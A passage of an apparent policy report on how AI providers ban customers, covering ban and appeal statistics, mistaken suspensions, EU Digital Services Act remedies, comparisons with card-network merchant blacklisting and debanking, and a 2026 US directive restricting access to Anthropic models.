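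Ramzanali and Rajan argue that frequent changes in which company leads don't protect customers, because each leader could exploit its position for the months it was ahead, a pattern they call "serial monopoly". How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. Brookings judged the leading models about equal at coding in early 2026 and thought Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5 gave customers another alternative. A company that needs a particular model's strengths, or whose users insist on Claude, has fewer options. Even a company with good alternatives must rewrite and retest its software before it can switch.

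A customer's chances of finding another provider also depend on why the first one refused it. Anthropic gained from serving Cursor after OpenAI withdrew, because the quarrel was between OpenAI and Musk. Parler was less fortunate, because what worried AWS would have worried most large hosts. Competition therefore protects customers best when one company refuses them over its own commercial dispute, and poorly when every provider fears the same scandal or lawsuit, which is also when a mistaken accusation does the most harm.

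Notice makes switching easier, and Windsurf had at most five days to prepare, compared with Cursor's 76. A provider that fears an attack may need to act within minutes, but one that dislikes a customer's new owner can usually wait. Requiring providers to give notice before refusing service, unless they have an urgent safety reason, would have helped Windsurf considerably and still let Anthropic choose its customers.

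Such a rule would work only if someone could tell which reason was genuine, and that is often disputed. 卜 reports that researchers called Anthropic's hidden restrictions in Fable 5 anticompetitive, while the company cited security risks from foreign adversaries. OpenAI's distrust of SpaceX is hard to separate from its long feud with Musk. The event that prompted a refusal is often a better guide to the real reason than the provider's explanation. Windsurf and Cursor lost access when their ownership had changed or was expected to change, and neither seems to have changed how it used the models shortly before. AWS, by contrast, pointed to specific posts on Parler.

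Ownership can still be a sound reason for concern if the new owner has broken contracts before, as OpenAI says Musk's companies have. To test that claim, a regulator would have to examine evidence of the alleged breaches and check whether OpenAI had cut off other customers for similar ones. It would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Fraudsters could delay their removal if providers had to justify every refusal, but customers would usually fail if they had to prove that the provider had a commercial motive, because the provider holds nearly all the evidence. One compromise would be to put the burden on the provider only when the customer competes with it or criticises it.

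## Whether bans are accurate and open to appeal, compared with content platforms

Providers hold nearly all the evidence about the accounts they ban, so outsiders must judge the accuracy of bans mostly from figures that providers choose to publish. Anthropic publishes the most useful figures, reporting 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The table adds the two half-years in between, from Anthropic's August 2025 and January 2026 figures. An overturn is a ban that Anthropic reversed after the user appealed.

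| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each rose about eightfold, while overturns rose 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake in 2026, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. A single faulty batch of bans, later reversed, would also raise the overturn rate. Anthropic doesn't break its bans down by reason, so readers can't tell which of these happened. The totals may also count different things, because Anthropic mentions bans for breaking its terms of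 service or regional restrictions in its 2026 updates, but only the usage policy in its 2025 ones.

More than 96% of the bans in early 2026 led to no appeal. People who register accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal, but an innocent person with a free account may also just switch to another chatbot. If every overturned ban was a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts, or about one in every 270 it banned. Applying the 10.6% overturn rate for appeals to all 11.4 million bans would give 1.2 million mistakes. That is probably far too high, since it assumes that bulk-registered accounts were as likely to be innocent as the accounts of people who appealed.

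### How an accurate detector can ban many innocent users

Because most users obey the rules, false alarms can make up a large share of bans, as they do of flagged requests. Suppose 1 million of a provider's 100 million accounts break its rules, and its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. If the provider bans every flagged account, it bans 900,000 offenders and 495,000 innocent users, so about 35% of its bans are mistaken.

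Appeal figures might not reveal this. Suppose 3.5% of both rightly and wrongly banned users appeal, and reviewers reverse 30% of the wrongful bans they see. The provider would then report an overturn rate of 10.6%, the same as Anthropic's. But Anthropic's published rates would also fit a case in which every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and fewer than 0.4% of bans were mistaken.

A provider could narrow this range by having trained reviewers check a random sample of its bans, including those that nobody appealed. A sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. The provider could publish the result without revealing how its detector works.

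Reducing the errors is harder. For only 5% of the bans in the example to be mistaken, the detector could flag at most about one in 2,000 innocent users, a tenth of the earlier rate. Human checks before each ban would also help. If reviewers cleared 80% of the flagged innocent users and mistakenly cleared 5% of the flagged offenders, about 10% of the remaining bans would be wrong. Reviewing all 1.4 million flagged accounts at five minutes each would take about 65 people a full year.

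Few users appeal, so reviewing appeals takes fewer people. If each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals took ten minutes, about 75 full-time staff could have handled them all in the half-year. Cost therefore seems a weak reason for a large provider to leave appeals to software.

### What other providers publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, along with government requests for user data. It doesn't list how many accounts OpenAI banned or how many users appealed. OpenAI's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act do include enforcement figures, but only for users in the EU. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, these figures count warnings as suspensions of service, so the suspension totals would include people who never lost access.

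Under the heading for accuracy and possible error rates in its report for 2024, OpenAI gave no error rate for bans. It wrote that trained staff typically review the individual violations that can lead to a ban, and that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test. Software tracked each account's violations, sent warnings and could close the account after repeated misuse.

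OpenAI also wrote in that report that users could generally appeal and that a person would review the appeal. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated in May, is less definite. OpenAI "may" tell users the reasons for its decision and "may reassess" it if they appeal. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says more firmly that it reviews appeals.

Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 describes in general terms the mix of automated tools and trained reviewers used across its services. Google doesn't appear to publish how many Gemini or cloud accounts it bans.

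Users of other services may have even less to rely on. *Terms of (Ab)Use*, the AI Accountability Lab's analysis of generative AI contracts, found that only four providers hinted that people were involved in moderation and final decisions. The others could employ reviewers without mentioning them in their terms, but a customer can't insist on a human review that the contract doesn't promise.

### Known mistakes and disputed bans

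OpenAI has admitted to one large mistake in suspending accounts. On 5 June 2026, users began losing access to ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 pm UTC and announced about two hours later that it had incorrectly suspended some accounts, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had restored the accounts by 4:09 pm and emailed the users about their subscriptions.

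This recovery was quick, probably because so many people lost access at once that the error was obvious. Someone OpenAI bans individually may wait longer. The Chinese-language report *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (机器之心, 2026) describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking a program apart to work out how it functions). OpenAI restored the account after 11 days, apologised and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

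Users who appealed immediately may have been worse off than those who waited. In the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) complained of losing an account in the June mass suspension, appealing at once and being refused automatically. OpenAI then restored the accounts of other users who hadn't appealed. OpenAI's representative replied that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually.

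Outsiders can't settle that disagreement, but the reply confirmed that support staff can't reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review. Final decisions stop people from appealing endlessly, but they are harder to justify if OpenAI later discovers that its system was faulty, because a reviewer who refused an appeal before the discovery didn't know about the fault.

Two other posts on the forum illustrate how a ban could be mistaken, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed either story. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter says OpenAI banned them after they pasted in the résumés of people applying for jobs testing companies' defences against hackers. Such résumés are full of terms for hacking techniques. The recruiter says OpenAI refused their appeal with a standard message.

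The second post, *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, comes from a company that used the API for three small demonstrations on its website. The company suspects that someone stole one of its keys. If so, the detector may have flagged the requests correctly, but OpenAI wrongly attributed them to the company. To find that error, a reviewer would have to check where the requests came from and whether they resembled the company's usual traffic, because rereading the flagged text wouldn't reveal it.

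#### The November 2026 deactivations

Many more users complained in early November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) collected users' unverified reports of losing free accounts, shared team accounts and $200-a-month Pro subscriptions. Most said they had received no email and learned of the closure when they tried to log in. One developer said they had lost years of saved chats.

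If these users received no email, they also lacked the usual way to appeal, because OpenAI tells people on its help page to appeal through the link in the notification email. They could still write to the company's support or safety teams, but they would have to guess what they were accused of.

机器之心 found that the complaints came mostly from people who had resold API credit, shared accounts, bought subscriptions through countries with lower prices or used student discounts. Some said they had done none of these things. OpenAI had made no public statement by 8 November, and explanations online, such as that it was removing accounts before the new usage policy took effect, were guesses.

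The pattern suggests that OpenAI was at least partly enforcing its rules against resale and account sharing. It doesn't show how many bans were mistaken, since people who broke the rules have reason to deny it and people who kept their accounts have little reason to post. It is much weaker evidence of error than the June incident, which OpenAI confirmed.

### What European law requires of content platforms

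Social networks and online marketplaces have faced the same complaints for longer, and the EU's Digital Services Act now sets out how they must handle them. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why and how to challenge the decision. The user can complain to the platform, which has to reconsider. They can also take the dispute to court or to an independent body certified by a national regulator.

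Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, counted nine certified dispute settlement bodies. They are generally free for users because the platforms pay. The bodies' decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith.

Content platforms reverse many of the decisions that users contest. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports the European Commission's finding that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and that platforms reversed about 30%. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post by Maynard, uses the platforms' own data to calculate a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

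Anthropic overturns fewer bans on appeal than TikTok, but these figures don't show that it is more accurate. Most complaints to platforms concern posts or products, and each company decides what counts as a complaint. A company can also lower its overturn rate by rejecting valid appeals.

Outside bodies avoid that last problem, but the rate at which they rule against platforms overstates how often they find an error. By Maynard's count, they decided 7,770 disputes in the same half-year and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. Many of those rulings were probably default decisions, which a body makes in the user's favour when the platform fails to supply the disputed content.

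Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about six social media services, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) separates default decisions, which made up 72% of the total, from those where its staff could see the content. In the second group, staff disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Counting defaults as disagreements would have raised that to 88%. Even the 59% covers only people who cared enough to take their dispute to an outside body, so it isn't the error rate of moderation in general.

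Account suspensions on content platforms are the closest comparison with AI bans, and appeals against them have barely worked. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, and more than 5,000 fell within its scope. Platforms supplied enough material for it to decide fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in 35% of those. For most of the rest, the platforms either didn't send the post that had triggered the suspension or said they couldn't find it, and users who won by default often still didn't get their accounts back.

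Compliance also varies by company. User Rights, another certified body, found that content ended up as it had recommended in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in a larger role for such bodies, but these figures don't make the system look good.

An outside body would find AI bans even harder to review. Appeals Centre Europe asks a platform for the last post that broke the rules. A ban based on many harmless-looking requests, or on a payment card shared with another banned account, has no equivalent to that post. The provider would have to hand over private conversations and account records, and explain how it had interpreted them.

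### Which AI services the Act covers

A user's rights depend on how the Act classifies the service. According to the Institute of European Media Law (EMR, 2022), every hosting service must give reasons for its decisions, but only online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, must also run a complaint system and take part in outside dispute settlement. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so a ban over one may not trigger these extra duties. A catalogue where users publish their own versions of ChatGPT looks much more like a platform.

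OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT and its search function, the catalogue of GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. It states that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the internal complaint process that the Act requires. It doesn't specify whether these decisions include every ChatGPT ban.

Anthropic interprets its duties more narrowly. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of its chat service, Claude.ai, and the report's overview doesn't list them. Web search is probably one, since the overview mentions blocking links to illegal material through an outside search company. A banned Claude user in France therefore can't easily find out whether the Act entitles them to a complaint process or an outside review.

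Neither company lists its API among the covered services. A business whose product stops working after a ban may lose far more than someone whose TikTok video is removed, but it apparently has to rely on its contract.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), and has since raised the figure to 185.6 million on its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. Anthropic said its EU audience was "well below" the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

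From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service creates, including risks to fundamental rights, and pay for independent audits. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026) notes that fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. These duties require OpenAI to study and reduce risks across the whole service, but they don't give a banned person a right of appeal.

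The audits could still produce better evidence about bans. The Commission based its designation of ChatGPT on search, but *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If regulators accept that argument, they could ask how many people OpenAI bans by mistake. Otherwise, the audits may never cover the chat function, which is the part of ChatGPT that most people use.

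### The Oversight Board's first account ban

In 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews the company's moderation decisions, took up a permanent account ban for the first time. Meta had banned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The board agreed with the ban in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026) but criticised how Meta had reached its decision.

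Meta had reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. It had warned the account's owner repeatedly and restricted the account ten times, but the restrictions only blocked live broadcasts. Instagram had no penalty between that and closing the account. The board thought that temporarily blocking a user from posting would be fairer in some cases and more likely to change the user's behaviour.

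More than 750 people submitted comments that met the board's terms. Many said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation when they had posted nothing of the kind, or had refused their appeals within moments. The board couldn't verify these claims, but it drew up principles for platforms in response. Under these principles, companies should tell users which rule they broke and whether software made the decision, let them see this information after the ban, and allow them to explain themselves in writing.

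The board also argued that an appeal is useless if a company runs the same information through the same automated process again. In the case of the recruiter with the hackers' résumés, a classifier would probably flag the text a second time, but a person could read the recruiter's explanation and check whether it was true.

AI providers already meet the board's demand for penalties short of a ban, since they can refuse a single answer, slow an account down or suspend it temporarily. They do worse on statistics. The board wants companies to report how many accounts they close under each rule for immediate bans, how many closures followed a government request, and how the totals vary by region and language. Anthropic's single total of 11.4 million includes none of these breakdowns.

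The board's influence is limited. The case was a pilot, so the board made no formal recommendations to Meta. Users still can't appeal their own bans to the board. Meta chose to refer this case, and the threats in it were so serious that the board was likely to agree with the ban.

### Whether explanations help offenders

Providers have a reasonable objection to explaining every ban. Someone who learns that a shared payment card exposed their accounts will use different cards next time. This worry is realistic, because the Chinese operators OpenAI caught had studied how Facebook finds coordinated accounts.

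Some users also abuse appeal systems. Maynard found that very large platforms suspended users about 1.65 million times in half a year for repeatedly filing clearly unfounded complaints, and YouTube accounted for more than 90% of these suspensions. OpenAI warns that it may act against users who misuse its complaint process.

But a provider can name the rule and describe the conduct without revealing how it detected them. It could tell the recruiter that it had banned the account over a request for help with hacking on a particular date. A real hacker would learn little from this, because they know what they asked for, while an innocent user would learn what to explain, or that a stranger had been using the account.

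The objection is stronger when the reason for a ban is hard to separate from the detection method. If a provider bans an account only because it resembles a thousand others registered the same morning, any useful explanation reveals part of the method. The provider could still give these users a general reason and let them prove that they are real people, for instance with an identity check. Passing a thousand checks would be expensive for a fraudster, while a genuine user would have to pass only one. However, some people can't produce an accepted document or don't want to hand one over.

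A sensible provider might also give longer explanations to customers who have more to lose. A company that has paid for two years and serves thousands of users is unlikely to be using a disposable account, and it can't fix a problem such as a stolen key if the provider won't describe it.

### Losing a post and losing a tool

Content platforms' procedures don't fully suit AI providers, partly because users lose different things. A social media user whose post is removed usually keeps their account and followers, but one who is banned can't take those followers to another network, so the account is hard to replace. A banned AI customer has no audience to lose and can often switch to another model, but their work may stop within seconds, along with any product that depends on the account.

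Speed matters more in appeals against AI and cloud bans than in appeals over most posts. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to decide a case. That may be acceptable for a photograph, but a start-up whose product was down that long would probably have lost its customers or moved to another provider. An outside body could still correct the record and expose patterns of error, but the provider itself would have to handle urgent requests to restore access.

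If a provider restores an AI account while an appeal is pending, the owner can use it to cause new harm, such as by writing more malware. When a content platform restores a post, the risk is that people will see and copy it. An AI provider that suspects an attack therefore has good reason to keep the account closed until someone has reviewed the case.

For less serious suspicions, a provider could let the customer continue at a low rate limit or with a weaker model while a person reviews the case. For serious ones, it could at least let the customer download their saved chats and files, apart from illegal material, much like the read-only mode that the Oversight Board suggested for Instagram. The developer who reported losing years of chats in November would then have kept most of them, even if OpenAI was right to close the account.

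## What payment networks show about private regulators

Visa and Mastercard became private regulators long before AI providers did. They decide what shops around the world may sell, and a shop that breaks their rules can find it hard to take cards anywhere. Unlike content platforms, which deal directly with the users they ban, Visa and Mastercard have no contract with these shops.

### How the rules reach a merchant

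A card payment involves two banks. One issued the customer's card, and the other, called the acquirer, collects the money for the merchant. The card network connects the two banks and makes rules for both. Many merchants also use a payment processor such as Stripe, which deals with the acquirer for them.

Mastercard (2026) makes acquirers responsible for every merchant they serve and can fine them when a merchant breaks the rules. Visa also holds acquirers responsible for overseeing their merchants. Mastercard forbids illegal sales and any others that, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", may damage its goodwill. The June 2026 edition of Mastercard's rules covers AI-generated images and lists unauthorised synthetic depictions of real people among its examples of offensive material.

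Suppose a small website sells AI-generated pictures, and one of them shows a real actress in a sexual scene. She complains to Mastercard, which finds that the site takes its cards, opens a case and notifies the acquirer. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) normally gives the acquirer five business days, or two if the police referred the case, to reply with a plan for fixing the problem, its contract with the site and the site's sales figures.

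The standard fine is $200,000. An acquirer that can prove the sales began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice may pay $2,500 a day instead. Mastercard may also reduce the fine if the acquirer stops the sales within two business days. The reduction is 75% if the acquirer already pays an approved company to monitor its merchants, and 25% if it doesn't. An acquirer that takes three business days gets no reduction, which could cost it $150,000 if it has monitoring in place.

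The acquirer could satisfy Mastercard by making the site remove the picture, but closing the account is safer. If the site takes $20,000 a month by card and the acquirer keeps 0.5%, the acquirer earns $100 a month from it, and the full fine would equal more than 160 years of that income. Mastercard lets the acquirer ask a senior executive to review the fine, but under its procedure for these cases, Mastercard asks the acquirer, not the merchant, for a response.

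Networks also use statistics to put pressure on acquirers. Visa (2025) measures fraud and disputed payments every month and requires acquirers and merchants above its thresholds to reduce their risk. According to the payment company Checkout.com, when a merchant is above the "excessive" threshold, Visa charges $8 for each payment that a customer disputes or a bank reports as fraud (*What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*).

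Some acquirers respond by dropping whole categories of merchant. *Visa's Integrity Risk Program* (2023), published in the trade magazine The Green Sheet, predicted this when Visa tightened its rules for high-risk businesses, but also predicted that the merchants would move to acquirers that had built the systems to serve them.

### The list of terminated merchants

After closing the picture site's account, the acquirer has five calendar days to add the site to MATCH Pro, Mastercard's shared database of terminated merchants. It must do this if it has reason to believe the site made illegal sales or broke certain Mastercard standards. Other grounds for listing include too many disputed payments, fraud, insolvency and poor data security.

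Every acquirer must search the database before accepting a new merchant. The search compares the names, addresses, phone numbers and tax numbers of businesses and their owners, and catches near matches such as "Rogers" and "Rokers". If the owner of the picture site starts a new company, the next acquirer will probably still find the entry.

Entries stay on the list for five years. Mastercard removes one early if the bank that made it reports that it did so by mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor data security has fixed the problem. The Green Sheet calls these grounds "extremely limited". The site's owner could delete the picture, never sell another like it and still stay on the list. To correct an error, the owner would usually have to persuade the bank to report it.

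The list has some safeguards. The acquirer must tell a listed merchant who added it to the list and under which reason code, and must answer a request for removal within 30 days. Mastercard also states that acquirers may accept a listed merchant. But an acquirer that does so takes on a customer another bank has dropped and would be liable for any new violation, so many will presumably refuse.

### Pornhub, 2020

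The networks' best-known refusal to process payments followed a New York Times column of 4 December 2020, in which Nicholas Kristof accused Pornhub of showing videos of child abuse and rape. CNN (2020) reported that Mastercard investigated and found evidence to support the claims. On 10 December both networks blocked payments to the site, according to the Associated Press (2020).

Mastercard said it ended the use of its cards on Pornhub because it had confirmed unlawful content there, and it told the banks that served the site to stop accepting the cards. Visa cited allegations of illegal activity and suspended payments while it investigated, as *Visa, Mastercard dump Pornhub over abuse video claims* reported.

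Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, called the allegations "irresponsible and flagrantly untrue". According to TechSpot's *Mastercard and Visa cut ties with Pornhub following New York Times expose* (2020), Pornhub nevertheless responded to the column by blocking most downloads and barring unverified users from uploading. Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* says Pornhub removed millions of videos within days of losing card payments. The column alone may have produced some of these changes, but a prosecution would almost certainly have taken longer than six days to have any effect.

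Mastercard's 2025 manual sets rules for every adult site that takes its cards and lets users upload material. The site must verify each uploader's age and identity, review all content before publishing it and resolve complaints within seven business days. Anyone shown in a video can ask the site to remove it. If they claim their consent was legally void and the site disagrees, the site must pay for a neutral body to settle the dispute. These rules protect people who may have suffered serious harm, and they apply across borders even though no legislature has voted on them. Mastercard offers no similar neutral body to merchants on its list.

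### Steam and itch.io, 2025

Five years later, a campaign against video games had a much less clear result. The group Collective Shout objected to *No Mercy*, a game that the independent store itch.io had carried briefly before banning it in April 2025. On 11 July, Collective Shout published an open letter to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, Discover, Paysafe and Japan Credit Bureau. According to 404 Media, the group urged them to stop processing payments for stores with "rape, incest and child sexual abuse-themed games".

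Steam, the largest store for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content" on 15 July. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reported that Steam's new guidelines required developers to comply with the standards of payment processors and financial institutions. On 23 July itch.io hid every game marked as adult from its search and browsing pages. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io apologised to users for the sudden change and said that its payment processors had been scrutinising its content after a campaign.

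On 1 August 2025, Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game stores (*Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content*). It said it allowed all lawful purchases and only required merchants to prevent unlawful ones.

*Mastercard denies pressuring game platforms, Valve tells a different story* reports that Valve, which owns Steam, said Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had instead contacted payment processors and acquirers. Valve told the processors that its policy was to sell games that were legal to distribute. Valve said the processors rejected this, citing the risk to Mastercard's brand and Mastercard's rule on brand-damaging sales.

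Both accounts could be true. Mastercard's rule can make a processor nervous even if Mastercard never looks at a game, and each company between Mastercard and Valve has reason to interpret the rule strictly. But Mastercard's claim that it allows all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with its own rules, which also forbid lawful sales that it thinks could damage its goodwill.

The effects differed between the stores. Steam removed particular games, while itch.io cautiously began listing adult games again on 31 July, according to TweakTown's *Mastercard's policies led to adult game censorship*. Another store, GOG, gave away 13 adult games in protest. 404 Media asked the organisations that signed the open letter whether they had tried to verify its accusations, and got no answer.

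Mastercard took responsibility for cutting off Pornhub and named the violation it had found, but nobody took responsibility for the removal of the games. Steam blamed the payment companies, Mastercard denied involvement, and the games' developers had no decision-maker to appeal to.

### The debanking dispute

By then, American politicians were more concerned about a different group of refused customers. After the Capitol riot of January 2021, several payment companies cut off groups linked to Donald Trump, and Stripe stopped processing payments for his campaign. Critics call such refusals of financial services "debanking". On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, that condemned debanking over politics, religion or lawful business. The order told federal agencies to make sure banks judged customers individually and on objective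 risks (Phillips, Hardy and colleagues, 2026, *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry*).

Bank supervisors also stopped considering reputational risk, the danger that serving an unpopular customer will damage a bank's standing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had begun removing the term from its guidance in March 2025. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then proposed a rule forbidding their staff to penalise banks for reputational risk. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the FDIC's board approved the final rule on 7 April 2026.

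In December 2025 the OCC reported that nine large banks had restricted services to lawful businesses such as coal mining, firearms and adult entertainment, or had required extra approval to serve them. The new rule gives banks one less reason to refuse such customers, but it restrains only bank supervisors. Mastercard's brand rule, which works similarly to reputational risk, was still in force in June 2026.

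On 26 March 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to the chief executives of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. He warned them that refusing customers over their political or religious views could break the federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A refusal could be deceptive if it contradicted the company's own terms of service, and unfair if it caused substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed.

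In its letter to Visa, the FTC (2026) also objected to networks that "turn a blind eye" when their member banks debank people. This would make Visa responsible for its banks' refusals to serve people, as well as for misconduct by the banks' merchants. The FTC didn't accuse Visa of a specific violation, and its argument that discrimination is an unfair practice may not hold up in court. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that no court has tested the argument, and that another federal agency lost a case in which it made a similar claim.

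#### "Governments made us gatekeepers"

The finance industry replies that governments gave it this role. Phillips and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, point out that regulators and law enforcement expect financial institutions to act as "gatekeepers" and keep criminals out. A bank that fails can face civil or criminal penalties. American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking* reports that Bank of America, JPMorganChase and Capital One blame their regulators for account closures. It also cites a Cato Institute study that found that regulatory pressure, rather than political or religious bias, probably explained most cases.

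McKenzie explains in *Debanking (and Debunking?)* how this pressure can lead many banks to refuse the same customer without consulting one another. Each bank must list high-risk activities and follow its own policy. The lists are similar, so a corner shop that also transfers money may find that most banks don't want it, because the extra checks would cost more than its account earns. McKenzie, who used to work at Stripe and still advises it, adds that most people who lose an account have cost the bank too much, and that they typically open another elsewhere.

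The law also accounts for much of banks' silence about why they close accounts. American banks file about 4 million suspicious activity reports a year, and telling a customer about one is an offence. Many banks also withhold the reports from staff who talk to customers, so those staff may not know why the bank closed an account.

This reply is convincing for closures linked to money laundering. It explains the Steam case less well, because the known pressure came from a campaign group and a private rule. But governments do press payment companies over content. In 2025, attorneys general from both parties asked Visa and other companies how they withdrew payment services from deepfake tools, according to Payment Expert. A card network that acted on this request could put an AI service out of business even if every model developer were willing to supply it.

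Knight and Mitchell, in *Private Policies and Public Power*, draw the opposite conclusion from the government's role. Banks receive valuable public privileges, including deposit insurance and protection from unlicensed competitors, to support lawful commerce. Knight and Mitchell therefore think banks shouldn't use their position to impose their own policies on other industries. Model developers have no banking charter or deposit insurance, so their customers can make little use of this argument.

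### How far AI providers resemble card networks

Visa and Mastercard dominate card payments in much of the world, as three developers dominate business spending on access to AI models. But most shops need to accept both cards, because customers decide which ones they carry. A shop that can't take Mastercard loses sales every day, whereas a company that uses AI needs only one suitable model and has to do the work of switching only once.

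AI companies less commonly apply pressure through intermediaries, since most customers deal directly with a developer or cloud host. OpenAI's rule that intermediaries need its approval makes its system more like the card networks'. A routing service that could lose its approval over one customer would have the same reason as an acquirer to drop that customer quickly. OpenAI might then be able to say truthfully, as Mastercard did, that it had never asked for the ban.

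It is not publicly known whether AI companies share lists of banned users. The bans that OpenAI and Anthropic have described seem to be based mostly on each company's own records, but companies could exchange names without announcing it. The closest known arrangement is the aligned enforcement that OpenAI expects of approved intermediaries. If Huxiu is right that every intermediary must refuse a user banned by one of them, this rule would be stricter within OpenAI's market than Mastercard's list, which lets each acquirer accept a listed merchant.

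A list of banned users shared between developers would be easier to build now that some of them check passports. It would make a ban much harder to escape, but it would also spread mistakes. Under Mastercard's five-day deadline for adding names, the security researcher whose account OpenAI restored after 11 days would have been reported to every other company at least six days before OpenAI reversed the ban. A provider that overturned a ban would also have to tell everyone who had seen the original entry. At a minimum, the list would need a rule like Mastercard's, which lets merchants learn who listed them and why.

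AI providers have fewer legal duties than banks to police their customers, so the law doesn't require most of their bans. They also have no general equivalent of the rule that bars banks from disclosing suspicious activity reports, so a provider that refuses to explain a ban is usually doing so by choice.

Providers can also see more of what their customers do than card networks can. Visa learns almost nothing about the content from a payment for "digital content", and Mastercard requires acquirers to be able to give it a temporary login to see behind an adult site's paywall. A model developer normally receives the customer's actual request, and can refuse it and still answer the next one. A card network usually has to threaten a merchant's whole card business to stop one kind of sale. A developer therefore has less excuse for banning an entire company over a single ambiguous request than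 an acquirer has for closing a shop's account. However, the developer's more precise control depends on reading people's private work, which card networks don't do. Hosts that only rent out computers are closer to card networks in this respect.

The most serious flaw in the comparison is that a model, unlike a card network, can be copied. Someone with all of Mastercard's software still couldn't take a payment, because the network depends on agreements with thousands of banks and on the cards people already carry. A model is a set of numbers in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it without the developer. Developers of open-weight models publish these files, and someone could steal a closed model's file.

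A merchant on Mastercard's list may have to manage without cards for five years, while a banned AI user can switch to an open-weight model, perhaps a weaker one, the same day. This limits both the harm a provider can do by refusing someone unfairly and what a ban can achieve against someone dangerous. It would also make the FTC's unfairness argument harder to use for banned AI customers. Ferguson relied on Visa's market power to argue that people can't reasonably avoid the harm of a refusal. An AI provider could answer that its former customer had other models available, and the customer would have to show that none of them could do the same work.

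## What happens when a government tells a provider whom to serve

Until June 2026, AI providers had little reason to say, as banks often do, that governments make them close accounts. That month, the American government told Anthropic who could not use its two most advanced models. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon because it had tried to limit what the military could do with Claude.

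### The export-control order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It required federal agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and the government would help choose those partners. Under another clause, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

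Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to stop every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours.

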